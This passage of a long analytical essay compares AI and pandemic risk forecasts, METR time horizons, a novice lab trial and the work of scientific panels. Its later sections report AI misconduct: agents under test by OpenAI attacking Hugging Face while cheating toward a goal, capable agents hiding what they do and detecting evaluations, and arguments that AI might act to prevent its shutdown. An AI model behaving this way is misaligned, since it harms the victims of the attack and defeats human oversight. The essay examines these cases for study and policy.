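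The two sides disagreed less when the institute asked about a longer period. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. For the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad, and the worried participants gave 40%. But they still disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worried participant expected this in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

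The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust arguments with many steps. The worried participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Each starting point is reasonable for some cases, and evidence due by 2030 can do little to settle which is right here. Assuming slow change works well for most forecasting questions, which is how superforecasters earned their reputation, but it would work badly for the period in which machines first surpass people, if that period is short.

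### Do the sceptics know the arguments?

Field examined another explanation, that many AI researchers dismiss the danger because they have never studied it. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. Their opinions fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that its users can always switch off, while the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, including self-preservation.

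Most respondents knew little of the research on AI safety. Only 21% said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on, because these are useful for almost any goal. Among people who knew the research on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that some of the scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

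His evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that the risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Being worried may also lead people to read about safety, rather than the reverse. About a tenth of the sample worked on AI safety, most of them recruited through a fellowship on the subject, and this group alone would produce a correlation.

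Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages at random: three warned about the dangers of technology and one was an ordinary news article about AI. None changed opinions by a clearly measurable amount. The passages took only a few minutes to read, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on it, could summarise the other side's arguments well, and hardly changed their views either. Ignorance may explain why some researchers have never considered the danger, but it does not explain why well-informed people continue to disagree.

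The survey found more agreement than the extreme values of p(doom) suggest. About 43% of respondents thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Many researchers evidently hold both views, which are compatible because a danger can be exaggerated and still be worth working on.

### What the estimates are good for

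*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that the tournament's long-range figures are closer to an opinion poll than to forecasts. That is a fair description of how little anyone has been able to verify them. Clancy, an economist who needed numbers for the risk of engineered pandemics, nevertheless calls them the best that can feasibly be produced, and thinks anyone who rejects them should explain why. A government that refuses to use any estimate will still spend some amount on prevention, which implies an estimate that nobody has examined.

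Comparisons between risks may be more reliable than the estimates themselves. Participants who gave a high estimate for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others, so part of each answer reflects general pessimism or optimism. That part largely cancels out when the same person compares two risks. The table compares the superforecasters' median estimates with the philosopher Toby Ord's from 2020, which cover a somewhat longer period and include existential catastrophes other than extinction.

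| Source of risk | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural causes such as asteroids | 0.0043% | 0.01% |

Ord and the superforecasters disagree about the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risks, although Hadshar writes that they agree. In her own figures, the superforecasters put the risk from AI at about five times the risk from nuclear war, while Ord puts it at a hundred times. They also rank nuclear war and engineered pathogens in opposite orders. But both rank AI first and natural causes last, despite very different starting points. The ranking also depends on the outcome. The superforecasters considered nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, at 4% against 2.13%.

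The written reasons are useful too, because people can check each one separately, which they cannot do with only the medians. Those who gave low figures for AI argued that progress might stall, that killing people in remote places would be very difficult, and that humans would defend themselves. Those who gave high figures argued that AI might use biological weapons, improve itself rapidly, or act first to prevent people from shutting it down, and that it might need to succeed only once. Test results since 2022 have weakened the argument about stalling but are irrelevant to the one about remote places.

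The size of the estimate matters for some decisions. Clancy asked whether society should try to speed up science, given that faster progress would bring both better medicine and engineered pandemics sooner. He calculated that the experts' forecasts implied a yearly extinction risk 140 times higher than the superforecasters' did. Under the experts' figure, one version of his model favored not speeding science up if the future was worth more than a hundred years of present welfare; under the superforecasters' figure, that threshold was vastly higher. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but a policymaker who trusted the experts would reach the opposite decision using the same model.

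For cheaper precautions, it hardly matters which group's estimate is used. With eight billion people alive, a 0.38% risk of extinction corresponds to about 30 million expected deaths, and a 3% risk to 240 million. Either figure would justify spending far more than research and monitoring cost. In the tournament, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers. Several sceptics in the adversarial collaboration made the same point about their own low estimates, and one said that even a 1% risk was high.

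## Can tests of the technology replace prediction?

The participants in the extinction tournament argued for months and hardly changed their minds, since nobody could check who was right. Other disputes are easier to settle, because scientists can test a harmless version of the danger. Biologists did this in the 1970s for one of their main worries about recombinant DNA.

### The polyoma experiments

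The worry began with one experiment planned in Paul Berg's laboratory. As *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes, the graduate student Janet Mertz started work in December 1970 on joining DNA from the tumour virus SV40 to a plasmid, a ring of DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. By June 1971 she had isolated a suitable plasmid and put it back into *E. coli*. She and Berg then dropped the plan to add SV40 after Robert Pollack and others warned that the bacteria might give people cancer.

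After Asilomar, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH led a direct test of this fear. They used polyoma virus instead of SV40, because polyoma infects mice and is not known to harm people. Stoker (1960) noted in *Studies on the Oncogenic Activity of the Toronto Strain of Polyoma Virus* that it caused tumours in newborn mice, hamsters, rats and rabbits. A mouse that catches even a little of the virus makes antibodies against it, so a blood test can reveal an infection that caused no illness.

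The team put the complete polyoma DNA into a plasmid and the plasmid into a weakened strain of *E. coli* K-12. They fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, and none of the mice became infected. The plasmid DNA on its own infected mice only if the researchers first cut the viral DNA free. The team also tried a virus that infects bacteria as the carrier. Injecting this virus could infect mice if it contained two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end, though far less readily than polyoma virus itself.

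*Science* published the main results in March 1979, four years after Asilomar. Much of the delay came from the safety rules, which required maximum containment for this experiment, so the team had to wait for a suitable laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. NIH had already relaxed its guidelines two months before the papers appeared. The wait did little harm, because the same rules kept risky work contained in the meantime. In the timing condition, the precautions lengthened both J and H.

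Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon objected in *Nature* later that year that the result with two copies showed a new way for viral DNA to infect an animal. They were right that this was possible, although infection required an injection. The experiments were strong evidence that this virus, in this weakened strain, would not spread by accident. They were weaker evidence about other genes and other bacteria, and no evidence about deliberate misuse.

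### A virology test for AI

Researchers have since tried to replace predictions about AI and biological weapons with tests, starting with a written one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a study of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert said 0.3%.

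The participants then answered again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026. One was that an LLM would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at diagnosing and fixing problems in laboratory experiments. On that assumption, the experts' median estimate of the risk rose to 1.5%. The increase of 1.2 percentage points corresponds to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

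Most participants thought that AI would not reach this level until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a non-profit, to measure how well teams of virologists did on the test. They found that o3, a model OpenAI released in April 2025, already matched the best team. A test could establish within months whether AI had reached the level that the experts had been trying to predict.

This does not mean the risk had risen fivefold. An expert who says "if AI passes this test, the risk is 1.5%" has to imagine an AI system that can pass it. If she thought this was five years away, she may have imagined a system much more capable than o3 in other ways. When a system passes so early, either AI is more dangerous than she thought or the test is a weaker sign of danger than she thought, and she cannot tell which from the score alone.

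A later survey suggests that forecasters did not adopt the higher figure. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists a similar question after o3 had passed the test. Their median for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. But some respondents may not have known about o3's result.

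The first panel also estimated how much precautions would reduce the risk. The median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their most advanced models closed and protected them against misuse, and companies that make DNA to order had to screen customers and orders. Developers have continued to publish capable open-weight models. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that refuses or steers away from 88.9% of harmful requests. Anyone who downloads such a model can try to train the refusals out of it, so the 0.4% estimate depends on a condition that the industry does not fully meet.

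### Novices in the laboratory

Unlike an LLM, a virologist who can explain why an experiment failed has usually learned to do experiments. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out that written tests do not measure manual skill or show whether a beginner can get useful help from a model. They therefore ran a randomised trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

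They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and assigned them at random to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no LLMs. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Everyone first had the same four-hour lesson in using LLMs. Participants then worked alone, with minimal instructions, for up to 39 four-hour sessions from 26 June to 22 August 2025.

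The participants had five tasks that together resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. Parry and colleagues had collected forecasts before anyone knew the results.

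| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

There were only nine successes in total, so the main comparison could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial like this would have had a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them.

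They therefore also pooled the results from all five tasks, using a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a drop of about a quarter in the chance of success and more than a doubling. Other results suggested a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, people with AI were more likely to reach the step, and they succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner.

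The records of what participants did suggest why the benefit was small. LLMs gave useful instructions for growing cells but often proposed wrong DNA sequences and ingredients, mistakes that a beginner may not notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it. People who used LLMs more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less.

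The models available on the first day included o3, which had matched the virologists. The results are compatible, because answering an expert's precise question is very different from guiding a beginner through weeks of practical work. But a government that had seen only the written test results would probably have been more alarmed than one that had seen only the trial results.

The forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on the written test and overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. Someone who concluded from the first mistake that experts always underestimate AI would have overestimated its help in the laboratory even more.

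The trial, too, could overstate or understate the risk. Participants received a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a criminal would have to obtain. But they had only eight weeks, could not ask anyone for help, and could not study the tasks at home. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that current AI could do.

The AI in the trial was no longer current when the paper came out on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. Participants could use GPT-5 from 7 August, two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 only from 18 August. A capability that doubled every four months would have grown about fourfold between the first session and publication. Nobody knows whether AI's help for laboratory beginners improves nearly that fast, and only repeating the trial could show it.

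Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters again after the results. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If a repeat found 25% success with AI and 5% without it, they would put the risk at 0.7%. A fivefold increase in beginners' success would therefore only about double their estimate of the risk, because causing an outbreak requires much more than laboratory skill.

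### METR's time horizon

The measure of general AI progress that forecasters cite most is METR's time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human takes. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do a large set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has each AI system attempt every task six times and works out how the system's success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

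According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers fit a logistic curve to these results. It can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, b is how steeply success falls, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, p is 50%. Suppose that h is two hours and b is 1. The system would then have an 80% chance on a task of 30 minutes and a 20% chance on one of eight hours. METR also reports the 80% point, which is always shorter than the 50% one.

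A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the system works on them, since AI usually finishes much faster than a person. It also doesn't mean that the system has a 50% chance of solving each two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

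*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

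In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models using a larger set of tasks. By the new estimates, horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, lowering some recent horizons by up to 20%.

Running such a test takes at least one or two weeks, so J is short compared with a laboratory trial. But METR soon began to run out of difficult tasks. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). To find the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a system usually fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours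 were unreliable.

### From 16 hours to a month

Forecasters often extend the trend to longer tasks. A working month is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings from 16 hours is

log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4.

| Doubling time | Time to reach 167 hours | Date, counting from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | March 2027 |
| 4 months | 14 months | mid-2027 |
| 196 days | 22 months | March 2028 |

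The starting point is as uncertain as the rate. With Claude Opus 4.6's interval and a four-month doubling time, a month-long horizon could arrive anywhere from about 5 to 20 months after that model. These estimates assume a 50% success rate. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, as in the example above, it will reach a month two doublings later, or another eight months at the same rate.

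*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, tested how much METR's results depend on its method. It allowed for errors in METR's figures for how long people take on the tasks, and it included failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if these times were consistently too long or too short by as much as individual people differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. At a four-month doubling time, this would move the dates by about five months either way. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

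In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questioned whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. He analysed the results of 26 systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with task length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between GPT-4 and o1, the leading systems crossed most of this easy range, so some of the progress of those years was less impressive than it looked. But the trend did not stall afterwards. In the original study, o3's time horizon was about 110 minutes in spring 2025. Growth to 12 hours by February 2026 implies a doubling about every three to four months, though the 12-hour figure is very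 uncertain.

Other critics object to the tasks themselves. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are unrealistic because a computer can score them, few of them penalize mistakes, and none requires working with anyone else. He adds that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace workers. METR accepts much of this. It likens the times it recorded to those of a new employee who doesn't know the project, and has found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it.

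Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal research tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. These data are better evidence about ordinary work than a set of neat exercises, but employees may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. Witkin's conclusion goes too far, because a steady seven-year trend is informative about well-defined software tasks, though it is a poor basis for predicting when AI will do whole jobs.

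METR has begun to address both problems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents a new set of measurements. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, so the 16-hour ceiling applies to the earlier set. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but AI did much worse on new tasks that required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

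### Capability and harm

Even a perfect extrapolation to 167 hours would predict when AI reaches a capability, not when someone uses it to cause harm. A system that completes half of all month-long software tasks could help a criminal break into a power company, but the criminal would also need access to the system, a reason to attack, and a target whose defenders had not already used similar AI to fix the weakness. The harm might come long after the capability, or never. It might also come sooner, since a skilled person can do plenty of damage in much less than a month.

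Jackson and colleagues argue that risk modelling has to go beyond isolated measurements of capability and trace how a hazard leads to harm. Engineers did this for nuclear power in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. They broke a serious accident down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each, and calculated how they might combine. This worked because they could list most of the ways a reactor might fail. Nobody can do the same for a general-purpose AI system that people use in thousands of different settings.

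A capability test is still useful in such a model because it replaces one guess with a measurement. The laboratory trial measured beginners' practical skill. Modellers still have to rely mostly on experts' judgement to estimate how many people would want to cause an epidemic, whether they could obtain what they needed, and how far an outbreak would spread.

### When tests stop working

Tests also become less useful as systems improve. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems solve nearly everything in it. Their scores then show that they have passed a certain level, but not which of them is better or how fast they are improving.

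Testers can add harder tasks, but these take longer to prepare. If METR wanted to time three successful human attempts at each of 100 month-long tasks, it would have to pay for 300 months, or 25 years, of skilled work, even if nobody failed. Many people could work at once, but it would probably still take at least a month. If the doubling time is four months, extending the longest task from 16 hours to a month delays the same problem by only about 14 months. Open-ended tasks are also harder to score, because people have to judge the answers and may disagree.

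Testers also depend on the companies whose systems they test. The laboratory trial required versions of commercial models without the usual safeguards, and one of its two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board that approved publication, although Hong and colleagues report that the funders had no authority over the trial's design.

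Access is even more important for systems that companies have not released. METR's investigation of Anthropic, which surprised so many forecasters in November, took 11 weeks inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Anyone testing only its public models would have missed them. METR saw internal test scores and interviewed staff, but Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR found most convincing. Other scientists therefore cannot check METR's judgement that AI caused most of the faster progress. Even with full access, testers cannot assume that an AI system will behave in ordinary use as it does in a test.

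## Can scientific panels keep pace with the technology?

A test measures what one AI system can do, but governments usually want to know what all the studies together show about a danger, so they often ask a scientific panel, a group of experts appointed to assess the evidence. Panels gave the first collective judgements on ozone depletion and nuclear winter within about three years of the first warnings. That would be too slow for AI, where some capabilities double within months, so newer panels have tried to work faster.

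### From studies to a judgement

The best-known scientific panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies set up in 1988. It does no research of its own, but assesses what other scientists have published:

1. Governments agree on an outline, which tells the authors what each chapter has to cover.
2. Governments and scientific organisations nominate authors. A group of scientists whom the governments have elected chooses among them, looking for expertise and a mix of regions and opinions.
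3. The authors write a draft for other experts to review, then another for both experts and governments. They have to answer every comment in writing.
4. They attach standard phrases to the main findings to show how sure they are.
5. Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and all of them have to accept the wording. The authors can reject any change that contradicts the chapters.

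For the 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors assessed more than 14,000 publications and answered 78,007 comments.

The standard phrases belong to two scales. "Confidence" runs from very low to very high and depends on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. "Likelihood" expresses probability, using phrases such as "very likely" (at least 90%) and "exceptionally unlikely" (at most 1%). The scales let readers compare findings from different chapters, although David Budescu and colleagues found that people take "very likely" to mean well below 90%. The scales would be little help with extinction. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million by 2030 and 0.38% by 2100. Both would count as "exceptionally unlikely", though the second is 3,800 times the first.

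Governments take time to approve a summary and can remove statements that are true but awkward. In 2014, they cut graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income from one summary, though the material stayed in the full report. But a government that has approved a summary can hardly dispute it later. In the timing condition, approval lengthens J but may shorten A. It has not shortened A by much for climate change, since global emissions kept rising for decades after the IPCC's first report in 1990.

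The US National Academies don't have this step. A sponsor, often Congress or a federal agency, pays for a study and agrees on its questions, but cannot choose the committee or alter the report. The Academies publish proposed members' names for comment, check the nominees for conflicts of interest, and send the draft to reviewers whose names the committee learns only afterwards.

### The speeds compared

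The International AI Safety Report is faster than either. Governments commissioned it in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Advisers from about 30 countries and several international organisations comment on the drafts, but the writers decide what to include. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer and has been even faster.

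| Panel | Work began | Report published | Time taken | Age of newest evidence | Between full reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, physical science | September 2017 (outline) | August 2021 | 3 years 11 months | About 6 months | About 8 years, with some special reports |
| US National Academies, typical study | Varies | Varies | About 1½ years | Varies | Usually no regular updates |
| International AI Safety Report, first edition | November 2023 | January 2025 | 1 year 3 months | Under 2 months | About a year, with shorter updates |
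| UN panel on AI | February 2026 | July 2026 | 4½ months | About a month | About a year, with briefs on single topics |

The time a study takes can differ widely from the Academies' figure. Congress requested the latest study of nuclear war in a January 2021 law, and the report came out in June 2025. But the White House received a review of climate science less than a month after asking for it in May 2001, and in 2025 the Academies reviewed the harm from greenhouse gases in about six weeks. Other panels had already assessed the climate evidence many times, so the committees mostly had to check and update it. A panel can write quickly once the evidence has been collected, but it cannot speed up the experiments or investigations that produce it.

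Even a short gap between writing and publication can leave a report on AI out of date. Work on the first International AI Safety Report stopped on 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model that were much better than those of earlier systems, and Bengio had to add a note about them at the front of the report. The first shorter update came out in October 2025, and the second followed six weeks later.

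A slower panel can still be useful for looking back. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) describes a panel that reports every five years and answers the same 12 questions each time. Readers can compare its answers over decades, but the panel could not warn anyone in time about a capability that doubles every few months. In its latest report, the panel acknowledges that few people predicted, even five years ago, where AI would be today.

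### The United Nations panel

The General Assembly created the UN panel on 26 August 2025 to assess AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Its 40 members come from universities, companies, governments, charities and international organisations, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. Their terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates. The United States voted against the appointments.

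The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July, just before a meeting of governments in Geneva. The journalist Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, said at the launch that the members had written it in about a month and a half, with figures up to May, according to the UN transcript. A single round of expert review at the IPCC takes longer, about eight weeks.

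Choosing the members had taken five and a half months, nearly four times as long as the writing. A standing panel chooses its members only once every few years, so it can start on a new question at once. This helped the panel with its first thematic brief, a short report on a single topic, which appeared on 21 September. The brief assessed the attack on Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing, which OpenAI had disclosed in July. The panel finished within four weeks of getting the best evidence, an independent investigation that METR published in late August.

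The panel publishes the brief as an "advance unedited version" and plans to post corrected versions at the same address, with the old ones listed below. This is a reasonable way to publish sooner, with less polish. The first American guidelines on recombinant DNA stayed out of date for two years because they had no procedure for revision.

The next annual report is due for a meeting in New York in May 2027. The panel cites a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of software tasks that AI can complete. At that rate, the length will have grown three- to eightfold in the year after the data in the preliminary report. METR's finding in November that Anthropic was making much faster progress also came between the two annual reports. Thematic briefs can fill such gaps, but only for the topics the panel picks.

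Governments have moved more slowly than the panel. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Amandeep Gill, the UN envoy who coordinates the panel's staff, told Goldberg that 135 countries mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September, up from close to 50 the year before. The organisers of the summit in November did not intend to negotiate formal rules. Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries at the summit to agree on a framework for managing AI risks by next year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. The panel took less than five months for J, and A will probably take several times as long.

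### What the panel could not estimate

The brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, explains how training can lead AI agents to pursue goals that conflict with what people intended. It finds that more capable agents may be better at exploiting loopholes and hiding what they do. It reports that some experts find the worst outcomes, such as human extinction, plausible while others dismiss them as highly unlikely, and concludes that "[n]o reliable estimate of these outcomes' likelihood is available". It also gives no date for a severe loss of control.

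The brief shows that one possible cause of a very bad outcome already exists, but not how likely that outcome is or when it might happen. More time would probably not have changed this, since forecasters who argued for months in 2022 could not settle the probability either. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel says it does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control. The panel is right, but a government still has to decide how much to spend on prevention.

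The IPCC sometimes reports estimates that its authors don't fully trust. For its 2021 report, it used a study in which experts estimated how fast ice sheets might melt, with their answers weighted by Cooke's classical model. The IPCC kept these figures apart from its main projections, labelled them "low confidence", and warned that a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. The UN panel could similarly publish the range of its members' estimates, with their reasons. Its mandate already includes recording disagreements. Publishing forty estimates would not make them reliable, but it would show readers whether "no reliable estimate" means that the members differ by a factor of two or of a thousand.

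### Caution and consensus

Ressa told reporters in July that governments were getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She explained that when 40 scientists from different countries have to agree, they move towards the centre and demand the most evidence for the most contested claims.

In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues compared earlier climate projections with what happened. They found that scientists, particularly those on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), had underestimated some important changes and overestimated others less often. They suggest that scientists value restraint and fear being accused of alarmism more than they fear understating a change.

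Sea level is the clearest example. The IPCC's 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because the panel thought nobody understood it well enough to model. The panel said so in the report, but many readers remembered only the range. The next report, in 2013, included an estimate for ice flow and projected a rise of 26 to 82 centimetres. The 2007 range was too low and, like the early estimates of ozone loss, left out a process that scientists could not calculate.

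Panels can also exaggerate. Another volume of the IPCC's 2007 report claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was badly wrong. The claim came from a source that scientists had not reviewed, and it stayed in the report after the IPCC's own review.

A panel's consensus can therefore overstate a risk as well as understate it. Requiring agreement removes contested claims of every kind, so the resulting estimate is too low only if the removed claims are mostly both alarming and true. That seems to have happened fairly often in climate science. In AI, many contested claims are reassuring, such as the claim that progress will soon stall, and these are left out too. The report also describes only a "broad consensus", and no member is expected to endorse every point, although Ressa called it the minimum that all the members agree on.

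The General Assembly also limited the panel's mandate to non-military uses of AI, which excludes autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological dangers. The five-yearly study that Smith describes does cover military AI, and found that it had become a "transformative force in active conflicts". A government that read only the UN report would miss some of the ways AI might contribute to a war.

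### Evidence that belongs to companies

Much of the evidence on advanced AI belongs to the companies that make it, whereas climate scientists can take their own measurements with thermometers and satellites. According to the United Nations report, the companies being evaluated largely design the safety tests themselves, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. It adds that some AI systems may detect when someone is testing them. In a United Nations press release, Gill described the realities in the report as "independently verified". That description goes further than the report, whose authors assessed existing research and did not test any systems themselves.

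For the September brief, the panel used disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and an investigation by METR. These were better sources than usual. OpenAI had reasons to play the incident down, but Hugging Face, the victim, had its own records and no reason to protect OpenAI. If an incident happened inside a single company, nobody outside would have records of it, and the panel might never hear of it. The brief notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to notice every emerging pattern.

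Bengio chairs both the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report, and the UN report cites the safety report on several points, including the lack of independent testing. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between panels with different leaders and sources.

### Disputes over framing

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, accept that the incident happened but object to the panel's account of it. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. OpenAI had given them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules weakly, so a harmful shortcut was the logical result. They see the incident as a familiar failure of security and oversight that happened to involve an AI agent, and argue that the panel shifted attention from the company to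 the machine by choosing this case and treating it as a new kind of danger. They also object to reading the agents' written messages as evidence of motives, because such text only reflects what is plausible given the training data and the context.

The panel had anticipated some of this. The brief says that it uses words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for observable behaviour, and that this behaviour results from companies' choices about training and access. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes a passage listing ordinary security failures in network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring and response. Tucker and his co-authors reply that the brief doesn't follow its own warning about language. For example, it describes agents as having "willingly" risked their reward to benefit the group.

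The two explanations are compatible, because a company can be careless and also train agents that pursue goals nobody gave them. But they lead to different predictions. If poor security was the whole problem, better security should prevent a repeat even when the agents are more capable. If training makes agents look for ways round their restrictions, more capable ones should get past security that contains today's agents. One incident cannot show which explanation is right, and the panel chose it because it was striking, so it is weak evidence of how common such behaviour is.

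Tucker and colleagues would rely on making companies pay for the harm they cause, which requires no theory about extinction. This is a good argument for the incident in question, where the damage was limited and the company is rich, but a much weaker one for an existential catastrophe, after which nobody could sue. The brief makes a milder version of this point when it says that some losses may be too large for one company to cover.

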